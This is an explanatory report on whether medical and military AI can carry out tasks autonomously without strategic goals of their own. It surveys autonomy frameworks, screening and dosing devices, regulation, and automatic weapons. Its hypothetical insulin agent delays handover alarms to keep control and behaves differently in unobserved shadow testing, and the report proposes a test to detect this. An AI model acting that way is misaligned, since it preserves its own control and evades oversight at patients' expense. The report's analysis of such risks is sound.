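# Whether medical and military AI can carry out tasks on its own without strategic goals of its own

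## What separates a task from a goal

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy, at its most basic, as a machine's ability to do a job without human input. A household thermostat meets that definition. Hospitals and armed forces want much more autonomy than this, because a scan may need reading when no specialist is awake, and a rocket can arrive before anyone has time to approve a response. But neither institution wants a machine that decides for itself what the treatment or the war is for, or that works against the people who switched it on. Whether a machine can carry out tasks independently without also setting its own goals depends on engineering, on law, and on what people mean by "task" and "goal", since the word "autonomous" commonly covers independence in both.

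Four systems can all run without a person guiding each step, yet differ in how much a person has decided beforehand. A program marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A missile homes in on the emissions of an enemy radar. An agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a result, choosing each in light of the last) adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin day and night. Another agent reads intelligence reports and proposes courses of action to a military commander, such as crossing a river tonight or waiting and shelling the far bank.

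### Tasks, subgoals and strategic goals

The operator is the person or institution that gives a system its work and is entitled to change or stop it. A task is a job the operator sets, with a stated result, stated limits and an end. The mammogram program's task fits this definition closely because the program takes in one image, produces a set of marks and then is finished.

On longer jobs, a system may choose its own intermediate results to aim for, called subgoals. The insulin agent might cut the evening dose to keep the patient's glucose from falling too low overnight. Nobody ordered that cut, but its only purpose is to serve the task. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining access to more resources, would help with almost any task. These are usually called instrumental goals. According to a well-known argument, capable systems will tend to acquire them whatever their task.

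A strategic goal is an aim that determines which tasks are worth doing, persists beyond any one of them, and can conflict with the operator's aims. A government's aim of ending a war on good terms is an example. An insulin agent would also have a strategic goal if it aimed to stay in charge of the patient, and if that aim outlasted the prescription and shaped what the agent reported to the nurse.

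| Case | Task | A subgoal within it | What a strategic goal would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram software | Mark suspicious areas on one image | Hardly any | Marking extra areas so that the hospital goes on relying on the software |
| Radar-homing missile | Strike a radar that a person has selected | Change course to regain a lost signal | Sparing or striking radars to influence how the war ends |
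| Insulin agent | Keep glucose within a prescribed range | Lower the dose before the night | Staying in charge after the doctor ends the treatment |
| Courses-of-action agent | Give the commander several workable plans by a deadline | Find out which bridges can carry tanks | Favouring plans that serve an outcome the commander did not choose |

The last column is hypothetical, and nothing in the job descriptions implies it. Two of the rows need qualification. A task needs an end point, and diabetes has no natural one, so the insulin agent's operator has to set one, such as a review date after which the agent's permission to dose lapses. The courses-of-action agent has very little power to act, since it only produces a document, but its subject matter is largely goals. To rank plans, it needs a way to weigh casualties against days of delay, which will come from its training if the commander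 has not supplied it.

### Freedom over means and freedom over ends

Researchers on software agents made a similar distinction in the 1990s. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which he later also called goal autonomy. In a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin's collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), he explained that a system with goal autonomy follows its own internal motives, while one without it executes orders with some freedom over when and how to act. This report uses the corresponding terms task autonomy, the freedom to choose how to carry out a task that someone else has set, and goal autonomy, the freedom to choose or revise the ends themselves.

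Castelfranchi also insisted that autonomy is relational, meaning that a system is autonomous from someone in some particular respect. The missile is autonomous from the pilot in steering but not in the choice of radar. One of the dimensions he listed in 2012 was autonomy in believing, which means having independent sources of information and resisting wrong information from others. An operator may want plenty of this, since a missile ought to ignore a decoy and an insulin agent ought to discount readings from a sensor that has come loose. A system can have this independence about facts without any independence about its goals. In lecture slides, Castelfranchi (2011) called goal autonomy the complete and true form of autonomy and ranked executive autonomy below it. A hospital has reason to reverse that ranking, because executive autonomy is the kind it has a use for.

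A more formal account comes from Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*. They build up from things to agents by asking which of a thing's sets are non-empty:

- an object has capabilities;
- an agent is an object that also has goals, its own or ones that somebody ascribes to it;
- an autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations.

A knife becomes my agent when I use it to cut a steak. A robot that rivets panels onto an aeroplane is also an agent, but it would be autonomous only if it had motivations such as hunger or achievement. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In the framework, each motivation is a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is its kind, *v* is its strength as a number, and *b* marks whether that strength is fixed or varies. Hunger grows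 stronger the longer the agent goes without food. When a motivation passes a threshold or outweighs the others, the agent searches a store of known goals and adopts the one that would most relieve its motivations.

An agent without motivations takes on whatever goal its user assigns. An autonomous agent, meaning one with motivations of its own, adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves those motivations, so its operator has to persuade it. Luck and colleagues accept that, by definition, nobody can control this strong kind of autonomy from outside, and that control has to come from designing in the right motivations. They add that such autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control.

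The insulin agent exposes a weakness in the formal definition. When glucose drifts out of range, a number rises and the agent adopts the goal of giving a correcting dose. This fits the framework's triple with a variable *v*, so the insulin agent would formally count as autonomous in the strong sense, as would many thermostats. Requiring motivations to be non-derivative does little to exclude it. The agent's concern with glucose comes from a prescription, but designers also install a robot's "hunger" for battery power, an example that Luck and colleagues cite. The better distinction is the range of goals a motivation can produce. Greed can produce any number of unrelated goals and persists after the robbery, while out-of-range glucose produces only doses. A strategic goal is therefore better defined by what it governs and how long it lasts than by whether it began inside the machine.

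### What scales of autonomy measure

Luck and colleagues concede that the weaker notion of autonomy, as independence from others, has the advantage that people can measure it, because it comes in degrees. This probably explains why most scales of autonomy measure independence.

Scharre and Horowitz, writing about weapons, argue against a single scale of autonomy and instead separate three dimensions that vary independently. The first is the relationship between person and machine. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before continuing; with a human on the loop, it continues while a person watches and can intervene; with a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The second is the machine's complexity, from a tripwire up to a robot that teaches itself to walk. The third is the kind of decision the machine takes over. A toaster and a landmine are both simple, and both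 run without anyone in the loop, but they do very different jobs. The Center for a New American Security, which published their paper, calls the choice of task the most important of the three in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

After launch, nobody can recall a fire-and-forget homing missile or the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over a wide area searching for radars. A person chooses the homing missile's target before firing, but the Harpy's operator specifies only a class of target and an area, and does not know which radar the weapon will hit.

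This dimension comes closer than the others to the question of goals. In the CNAS presentation's example, a self-driving car changes lanes by itself and may pick its own route, but a person presumably still chooses the destination. Scharre and Horowitz apply the idea to functions such as tracking, target selection and detonation, all of which are subordinate to the decision that a class of target is worth destroying. CNAS notes that even a weapon that selects its own targets would operate under instructions and rules of engagement that humans wrote. The Harpy, for example, has wide autonomy over its tasks but none over its goals.

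Scales for software agents have a similar gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the site of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator (in the narrower sense of someone who directs the work step by step), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can rank low because it must consult its user before every action, while a program that only runs calculations in the background can rank high. The scale is useful to a hospital deciding how to staff a system, but the essay defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. The goal therefore comes from outside the agent at every level, including the top one, and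 the scale has no place for an agent that sets its own.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent's goals separately from its autonomy. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. A separate efficacy scale covers how much an agent can change in the world. Efficacy accounts for most of the difference between the mammogram program, which passes its output to a person, and the insulin agent, which acts on a body. The goal scale runs from GC.0 to GC.5. Agents begin to break goals into subgoals at GC.3, and they also generate their own goal structures "in an unbounded way" only at GC.5.

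It is right to keep the scales separate, but it is less clear that self-generated goals should rank as the most complex, because an aim can be both simple and strategic. A machine with modest planning ability could follow the short instruction "Do not let them switch this off" across every task it received. A logistics agent might manage thousands of subgoals for an army without any of them being its own in any interesting sense.

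Commercial definitions of AI agents mostly concern means rather than ends. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey that found no standard definition of the term, quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's, which stresses control over how the system accomplishes them. Both companies are describing task autonomy. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) claims that agentic AI marks a shift from objectives that people specify to systems that evaluate and revise their own goals. If so, the separation between means and ends would already be breaking down. However, the article is theoretical, and the mechanisms it cites include agents that split open-ended problems into new subtasks and criticise their own output. A system can do both while pursuing a task that somebody else set,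 so these behaviours are evidence that it forms subgoals, not that it abandons the goal it was given.

### Authority and pursuit

The question of whether to "grant" an AI system strategic goals may be about authority, meaning the decisions an institution permits the system to make, or about pursuit, meaning the results the system actually steers towards, including when circumstances change and nobody is watching. Castelfranchi's list of dimensions separates autonomy in planning from the freedom to act, by which he means permission and rights. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add in *Founding Autonomy* that membership of an organisation narrows an agent's autonomy and can also give it powers it would otherwise lack. Those powers are authority, and an organisation can withdraw them by changing a rule or a password.

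What a system is authorised to do does not determine what it pursues. Suppose a hospital authorises an AI agent to adjust insulin doses and nothing else, but the agent has learned to delay the alarm that would hand control back to a nurse, because handovers lowered its score in training. The agent has no authority over who treats the patient, yet it acts to influence who does. A ministry could also give a spreadsheet formula the final decision on which regions get air defence. The formula would then have authority over a strategic matter without pursuing anything, since it would only add up columns.

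A machine can pursue a goal without having wishes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the same view of agency in general, allowing that a robot can carry out complex goal-directed work in a room without humanlike beliefs about the room. A machine pursues a goal if it keeps adjusting its behaviour towards a result. An operator therefore can't tell from a specification whether a system is pursuing a goal, and has to observe what the system does.

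### A task that leaves its ends open

The instruction "reduce deaths on this ward" leaves almost everything undecided for an agent that controls admissions, staffing and treatment plans, even though it sounds like a task. The agent could lower the number of deaths by catching infections earlier, but also by transferring dying patients to another ward, refusing to admit the frailest, or prolonging treatment that a patient had asked to stop. That number is the agent's objective, the quantity it works to improve. It differs from what a hospital manager giving the instruction would want, which is presumably something like good care with fewer avoidable deaths and respect for the wishes of the dying.

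A human head of nursing would fill the gaps in a manager's instruction from training, law and ordinary decency. An AI agent has to fill them too, and whatever it uses will function as a strategic goal. It will determine which jobs on the ward are worth doing, last as long as the instruction does, and may conflict with other things the hospital wants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the same level as the ability to generate new goals, which makes sense here because the manager has handed over decisions about goals, probably without noticing.

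A narrower instruction would be to alert the duty nurse, until the shift ends, to any patient whose readings suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This instruction has a result, limits and an end. It is also a much smaller request, because the hospital still makes the hard choices. The difference between a task and a goal is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends as much on how the operator words the job as on how the machine works. "Keep glucose between these two values" is close to the sepsis alert, while "Propose a way to win this campaign" is closer to the ward example.

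To have task autonomy without strategic goals of its own, an AI system would have to do useful work without a person approving each step, in conditions its designers did not entirely foresee. Its subgoals would have to end with the task. It would also have to stay within its limits even when breaking them would improve the result, and let the operator change or stop the task.

The answer could be no for either of two reasons. Systems capable enough to be useful might regularly acquire aims that outlast or override their tasks. Or the work that hospitals and armies most want done might resemble the ward agent's job, which nobody could delegate without also delegating decisions about ends. Ordinary errors aren't evidence for a yes or a no, because a program that misses a tumour or a missile that hits the wrong radar has failed at its task without pursuing another. The answer could also differ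 between cases. It might be yes for the insulin agent and no for the ward agent, and a hospital would learn little about the second from a successful trial of the first.

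## Medical AI that acts without a clinician's review

Programs that examine scans and photographs are the simplest medical systems that can act without a clinician checking each result. More independent systems carry out several steps in a row, such as a surgical robot that clips and cuts tissue or software that calculates a diabetic patient's next insulin dose.

### From a scan to an action

The software receives a mammogram as a grid of numbers recording how bright each point is. A neural network combines those numbers, layer by layer, into a single score. Developers trained the network on a large collection of old mammograms with known outcomes. An algorithm adjusted the network's internal constants until images with cancer tended to score high and images without it low.

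Before a medical AI's score can trigger any action, people have to choose a threshold and decide what happens on each side of it, such as closing the case or sending it to one radiologist or two. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. One threshold might label 5,000 mammograms normal and miss one cancer among them, while a looser one might label 7,000 normal and miss four. Which is better depends on how many missed cancers people will accept for 2,000 fewer readings, and the network can't calculate that. Once people have made these choices, the system can run unattended. Grand Challenge, a site that catalogues medical AI products, lists a score, a triage recommendation and a draft report among the outputs of Vara's mammography software, which starts automatically once the machine has taken the image.

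Software that reads medical images has no variable for the hospital, the radiologist or what happens after the report goes out. It computes a figure from the current image, perhaps with the same patient's earlier images and history, and then starts afresh on the next patient. A chess program, by contrast, compares the positions its moves would lead to. To mark extra areas so that a hospital kept relying on it, the image-reading software would need some signal connecting today's marks with the hospital's later behaviour, and training on labelled images doesn't supply one.

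A company could introduce a strategic goal, for instance by tuning its network on whether customers renewed their contracts, so the argument covers only the usual way of building these products. A network can also learn something its developers did not intend. Zech and colleagues, writing in PLOS Medicine in 2018, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they often did worse at hospitals outside the training set. The networks could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, which was a useful clue because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. This shortcut reduced errors on the training images but could have harmed patients elsewhere. The networks were unreliable but were not pursuing a goal, and testing at new hospitals can reveal that unreliability.

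### Letting the score decide who looks

In Sweden's MASAI trial, a software score determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which software rated each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations rated 10 and one read the rest, all with access to the software's marks. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that the software-based system reduced readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system.

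The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, because finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that the method misses fewer dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole confidence interval falls below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for judging the method no worse, but the data remain compatible with a modest increase in misses. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, did not fall.

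This is strong evidence that a score can safely allocate radiologists' time. The health service set the goal, and the software influenced only the number of readers and where they looked. When the software underrated a cancer, one radiologist still had a chance to catch it, so the trial can't show what happens when no radiologist reads the images.

### Closing a case with no reader

IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI to work without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks that the pictures are usable and looks for signs of damage. Its output is an instruction either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another test in twelve months.

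In npj Digital Medicine in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial on which authorisation rested. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse 819. An independent reading centre, using better images than the software had, decided who had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of those patients and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. It would still have missed about one in eight patients with significant disease, who would have received a reassuring result and waited a year for another test. Abràmoff founded the company that made the software, but the preset targets and the outside reading centre limit how much that could have biased the results in its favour.

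VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a company announcement on an investor's site, reports that the Berlin firm Vara obtained certification under the EU Medical Device Regulation in September 2026 for what it calls autonomous triage. The software can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, while at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate places the software in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and covers organised population screening but not women who come in with a lump. According to Vara, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, yet European programmes have each one read twice. Vara's claim to be first applies only to breast imaging, since the EU cleared ChestLink to report healthy chest X-rays by itself in 2022, according to Slashdot's *EU Clears First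 Autonomous X-Ray-Analyzing AI*.

The published evidence for Vara's new mode is weaker than the certificate might suggest. Vara cites PRAIM, a study at 12 German sites in which radiologists read 260,739 women's mammograms with the software's support and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, against 5.7 in the comparison group. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, and that radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups were not randomised. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. The product was examined by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country authorises to assess devices, but Vara has not said which one. The notified body may have seen unpublished data on mammograms that no radiologist read. Screening programmes deciding whether to adopt the mode would want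 to see such data too.

Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to ATMON, a second system that monitors the first. ATMON sets each site's operating point, in effect the threshold, and tracks changes in X-ray hardware, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for further tests. If these move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the whole site to reading by radiologists. It thus enforces an operating envelope, the stated conditions within which a system may act alone. The image reader is a separate component with no control over the handover, and nothing in ordinary training on labelled images would reward it for keeping the work.

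ATMON's weak point is that it can be slow to detect faults. If no radiologist reads a mammogram, a missed cancer may only be discovered when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. At PRAIM's detection rate, a site screening 1,000 women a month would find six or seven cancers, and that count would vary by two or three by chance alone. A fault that caused one extra missed cancer a month could take more than two years to stand out. Faults that change many images at once, such as a new detector that makes every image darker, should show up much sooner in the daily signals.

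Both IDx-DR and Vara's software refer suspicious results to a specialist or a radiologist. They act alone when they find nothing suspicious, so their typical failure is a missed case that nobody has a reason to recheck. Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch straight away, and whether they can will depend on national guidelines.

### A robot that gives itself instructions

Subgoals appear once a system has to carry out a sequence of steps. SRT-H, a surgical robot that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their collaborators described in Science Robotics in July 2025, performs part of a gallbladder removal. It has two learned policies, which are rules that turn what a system observes into its next action. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "place a clip on the duct." The low-level policy uses that instruction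 and the images to move the robot's arms. If an arm drifts off course, the high-level policy issues a correction, such as "move slightly to the left," and the low-level policy tries again.

The researchers trained both policies on about 17 hours of demonstrations. They then tested the robot on eight gallbladders that had been removed from pigs and mounted in the laboratory, none of which it had been trained on. It completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each one without a person guiding its arms, although it needed several corrections per procedure and people changed its instruments.

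The high-level policy in SRT-H has little freedom to set goals, although it tells another policy what to do. The researchers chose the operation, and the demonstrations supplied the kinds of instruction it can give. It can decide that a grip has slipped and needs repeating, but it cannot decide to leave the gallbladder in. Each instruction applies only until its step is complete. Both policies learned by imitation, so training rewarded them for doing what the demonstrator did next and never for an outcome days later. They therefore had little basis for developing a longer-lasting aim, unless the demonstrations themselves contained one.

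SRT-H's likely failures are physical. The laboratory tissue it operated on didn't breathe or bleed as a living patient does. Mistaking one duct for another is among the worst errors in gallbladder removal, and training on a few dozen gallbladders will not have covered every arrangement of the ducts. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of around 30%.

### Insulin advice with a fixed centre

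UpDoc is software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. It closely resembles the insulin agent in the previous section, except that patients inject themselves. In a press release, the company calls it the first FDA-cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (UpDoc, 2026). The company looks forward to clinicians deploying agents that complete tasks autonomously on their behalf.

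Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) gives a narrower description, with conversation on the outside, structured data in the middle and a fixed clinical protocol on the inside. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, assumed for this description that the press release concerned the device the FDA cleared in December 2025 under the number K253281, but could not confirm it.

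The FDA's documents for K253281 support most of that description. According to the clearance letter and accompanying summary (FDA, 2025), the software determines its instructions solely from a treatment protocol that the prescribing clinician defines. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report glucose readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by typing or speaking. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* separates the Conversation Service, which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, from a Clinical Service. Neither document mentions a language model. Innolitics inferred the structured-data layer between the two services, partly from the company's patents.

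Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, one adjustment can't raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The software can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decrease it daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. Small increases can still add up. Starting from 20 units, four increases of 20% at three-day intervals would bring the dose to about 41 units within twelve days. The maximum dose that the clinician entered caps the total. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention rather than improvising a response.

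Because the dose arithmetic is fixed, the most likely serious failure is in the conversation. Innolitics sees the main risk as a language model extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place. A patient might mention having skipped last night's injection, and the software might record it as taken. The protocol would then see high glucose despite a full dose, and correctly apply a rule that raises the next one. This would be an ordinary error, but the conversational layer is also the only part of UpDoc where it makes much sense to ask what the system is pursuing. A language model has some freedom in what it asks and how persistently it follows up, and its training may have favoured replies that patients like.

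The FDA cleared UpDoc without clinical testing because it judged the product substantially equivalent to an existing insulin calculator, d-Nav. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. Its press release also cites a clinical trial at Stanford. Innolitics identifies this as a study of a voice-based assistant that finished in 2022, more than a year before UpDoc first made public claims about language models. The release describes the platform arranging follow-up tests and writing to the patient's medical record. The FDA's account of the clearance (K253281) doesn't mention ordering tests, so the clearance isn't evidence that the agency has approved that function.

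### Renewing a prescription in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which software renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state agreed to relax some of its rules for the pilot. A patient who already takes a medicine for a chronic condition answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the software checks the prescription history. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software renews that class without review.

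A clinician has already chosen the drug, and the state has chosen which drugs qualify, so the software decides only whether anything has changed enough to need a doctor. It fails when it renews a medicine that the patient should stop. Patients may not mention a new symptom, such as swollen ankles, because they don't know it matters, and the software can't detect it without being told. Politico reported that Doctronic had given regulators data in which its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is weak evidence that the software would detect a slow decline in someone who feels well, because urgent care is different work.

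Doctronic planned to charge a small fee per renewal. If it tuned the software to increase completed renewals, that objective would conflict with referring patients to a clinician. The company would still have chosen the objective, although a patient might find that hard to tell. A later section covers which outcome a medical system should optimise.

### How regulators bound the task

Device law starts from a product's intended use, which is the manufacturer's purpose in offering it. UpDoc's intended use is to manage medication for adults with type 2 diabetes, following a plan that a clinician specifies. The law requires a manufacturer to file again with the FDA if it makes a major change to the intended use. Intended use determines what a device is authorised to do, but not what its software has learned.

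The limits can change without a new filing if the FDA has approved the change in advance. UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, a list of permitted future changes, lets the company, but not the software itself, raise the maximum dose that a clinician can configure, add insulins and support dosing by carbohydrate counting. Every change must keep what the FDA calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

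Generative AI, which produces open-ended text or other content, fits this scheme badly because a device that can discuss anything is hard to confine to one use. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invites comments until 19 October 2026 on how the agency should respond. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

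The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes, activity (how independently a function acts) and the consequence of relying on a wrong output (from limited to severe). Lenz (2026) names the four levels of activity in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. The last column below is an illustration, since most of these systems are not generative and the FDA has not placed any of them on the grid.

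| Activity | FDA's example | Nearest system above |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A cardiovascular risk score | The rating in MASAI |
| Action-directing information | Telling someone to seek emergency care | UpDoc's dose instruction |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | None reported | SRT-H, if a surgeon stood by |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Vara's normal reports, Utah's renewals |

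A function can act independently and still rank below the top of the grid. The FDA ranks autonomously treating strep throat with antibiotics below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, and it places advice on adjusting insulin high even though the output is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction does not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights conversations that begin with general information and become more directive. A device could move up a level this way without anyone deciding that it should.

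The FDA models its testing on how doctors qualify, with standard examinations followed by observation in practice. Innolitics lists ten elements that the examinations could cover. One, scope maintenance and boundary adherence, tests whether a device keeps to its intended job when users try to trick it, make emotional appeals or steer it off task over a long conversation. Refusing legitimate requests also counts as a failure. Another element, which applies only to agents, covers planning within safe limits, recognising when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, stresses that the tests would apply to the finished device as patients and clinicians use it, and that results for the underlying model would not be enough.

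"Irreversible" will need a careful definition. Cutting an artery qualifies. A false all-clear on a mammogram is easy to reverse in principle, because the hospital can call the woman back, but nobody knows that there is anything to reverse. A checkpoint rule that considered only whether an action could be undone would therefore let through false all-clears, the most dangerous errors an image reader makes.

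Lenz, who works on device regulation, objects that the FDA discusses how to measure performance but does not explain how a manufacturer should specify what the device must do, even though pass marks should be based on that specification. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not state how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The agency also does not propose a separate framework for agents, and formal guidance could be years away.

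Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. The EU has postponed this requirement for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as meeting it. The company's announcement correctly describes the requirement as a future one, but its chief executive's post treats it as already in force. It is uncertain whether ATMON would satisfy Article 14. An automatic switch that returns a site to radiologists is a good safeguard, but it is one machine supervising another, and Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene.

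### Testing conduct and testing aims

These rules all concern what a system does or what people can do about it, and none requires a manufacturer to establish what goals its system pursues. This hardly matters for an image reader, because nothing in the steps from pixels to threshold could hold a goal beyond the image. UpDoc's dosing calculation can be checked by a better method than a behavioural test, because an engineer can read the calculation's rules and work out what they will do with any input.

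Neither shortcut works for a language model that plans and acts, and the FDA's proposed tests would be informative but incomplete for such a model. The previous section described a hypothetical agent that had learned to delay the alarm handing a patient back to a nurse. One of the ten elements measures how quickly a device escalates a worsening case, so the delay would probably show up, but an agent that was slow to recognise danger could produce the same poor result. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to present the same patient twice, once where raising the alarm ends the agent's control and once where it does not. An agent that is bad at recognising danger should be late both times. If it were late only when it stood to lose control, that would be evidence of an aim. Innolitics' list of the elements includes no such comparison, although a manufacturer could add one cheaply.

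An agent may escalate late because it recognises danger slowly or because it has learned to prefer keeping control. More training examples may help with slow recognition, but they won't necessarily remove the learned preference. The cause also affects which stage of testing can find the fault. In shadow deployment, which the FDA suggests as one way to confirm performance, a device runs alongside real care while its outputs stay hidden from staff, so its alarms don't transfer the patient's care to anyone. An agent that could tell its alarms had no effect might escalate promptly in shadow mode and delay only when a nurse would really take over.

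## Weapons that select and engage targets without an operator

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have let some of these weapons open fire on their own since about 1980. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and several weapons that meet it run on a few fixed rules, which makes it fairly easy to see what people decided in advance.

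### A gun, a missile and a drone

The US Navy and many other navies mount the Phalanx gun on warships to defend against attacks that come with little warning. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds. One radar sweeps the area around the ship, and a computer calculates each object's range, speed and heading. The computer then checks these against stored limits to determine whether the object is approaching the ship, is fast enough to be a threat and could still hit. A second radar tracks any object that meets these criteria. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without waiting for a person, at up to 75 rounds a second. The second radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can correct the aim until they hit the target. The gun stops firing when the object no longer meets the criteria.

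The HARM, an American missile, homes in on air-defence radar transmissions. The aircraft's crew normally selects one radar before launch, and the missile's seeker steers towards signals that match it. Crews can also fire a HARM towards a suspected site whose radar is off, and the seeker picks up the signal if the radar comes on during the flight. The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, searches for much longer. It can circle for up to two and a half hours after its crew programs in specific and finite objectives, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021).

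In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. A former Pentagon official cites such disruption in War on the Rocks as a reason armed forces need AI-enabled weapons. Some drones now carry a small computer that can finish the attack. The pilot flies towards the target by video and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that part of the picture and steers to keep it centred, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are rough wartime estimates, but a large gain is plausible where jamming causes most of the misses.

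| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Engineers set the speeds and courses that count as a threat; the crew decides when automatic mode is on | Which object to fire at, and when to start and stop |
| HARM | The radar, or the type of radar and where to look; the moment of launch | The path, and which signal matches |
| Harpy | The class of radar and the search area; fuel limits the time | Which radar to hit, and when |
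| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target and the moment of attack | The steering over the last stretch |

The crew of a ship with Phalanx did not write the limits that define a threat, so engineers who left the project decades ago may have set the target type.

### No ends of their own

Each of these machines makes choices, and they can be difficult. A Phalanx facing two missiles has to choose which to shoot at first. But its computer stores only a set of tracks, and it deletes each track once the object has gone. It has no variable for the ship's mission or for whether the crew will switch the gun off, so neither can affect its choices. A drone's tracker stores even less. It keeps reducing the distance between the marked patch and the centre of the picture until the drone explodes.

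The Harpy has the widest choice of targets, but it can't add bridges to its target list or determine that the enemy's radars no longer matter. All four weapons have task autonomy. Their subgoals, such as turning to regain a lost signal, end with the engagement.

This argument depends on how engineers built these particular weapons. A language model directing a drone swarm could also select and engage targets without intervention. It would fall under the same legal definition as Phalanx, but nobody could determine its aims from a list of speeds and headings.

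### How they kill the wrong people

In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, a Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso shot down a target drone and fired again at the wreckage as it fell. Some rounds hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The falling drone still qualified as a threat, and the gun's limits evidently took no account of a ship in the line of fire. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew ejected safely, and investigators blamed an officer who had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear.

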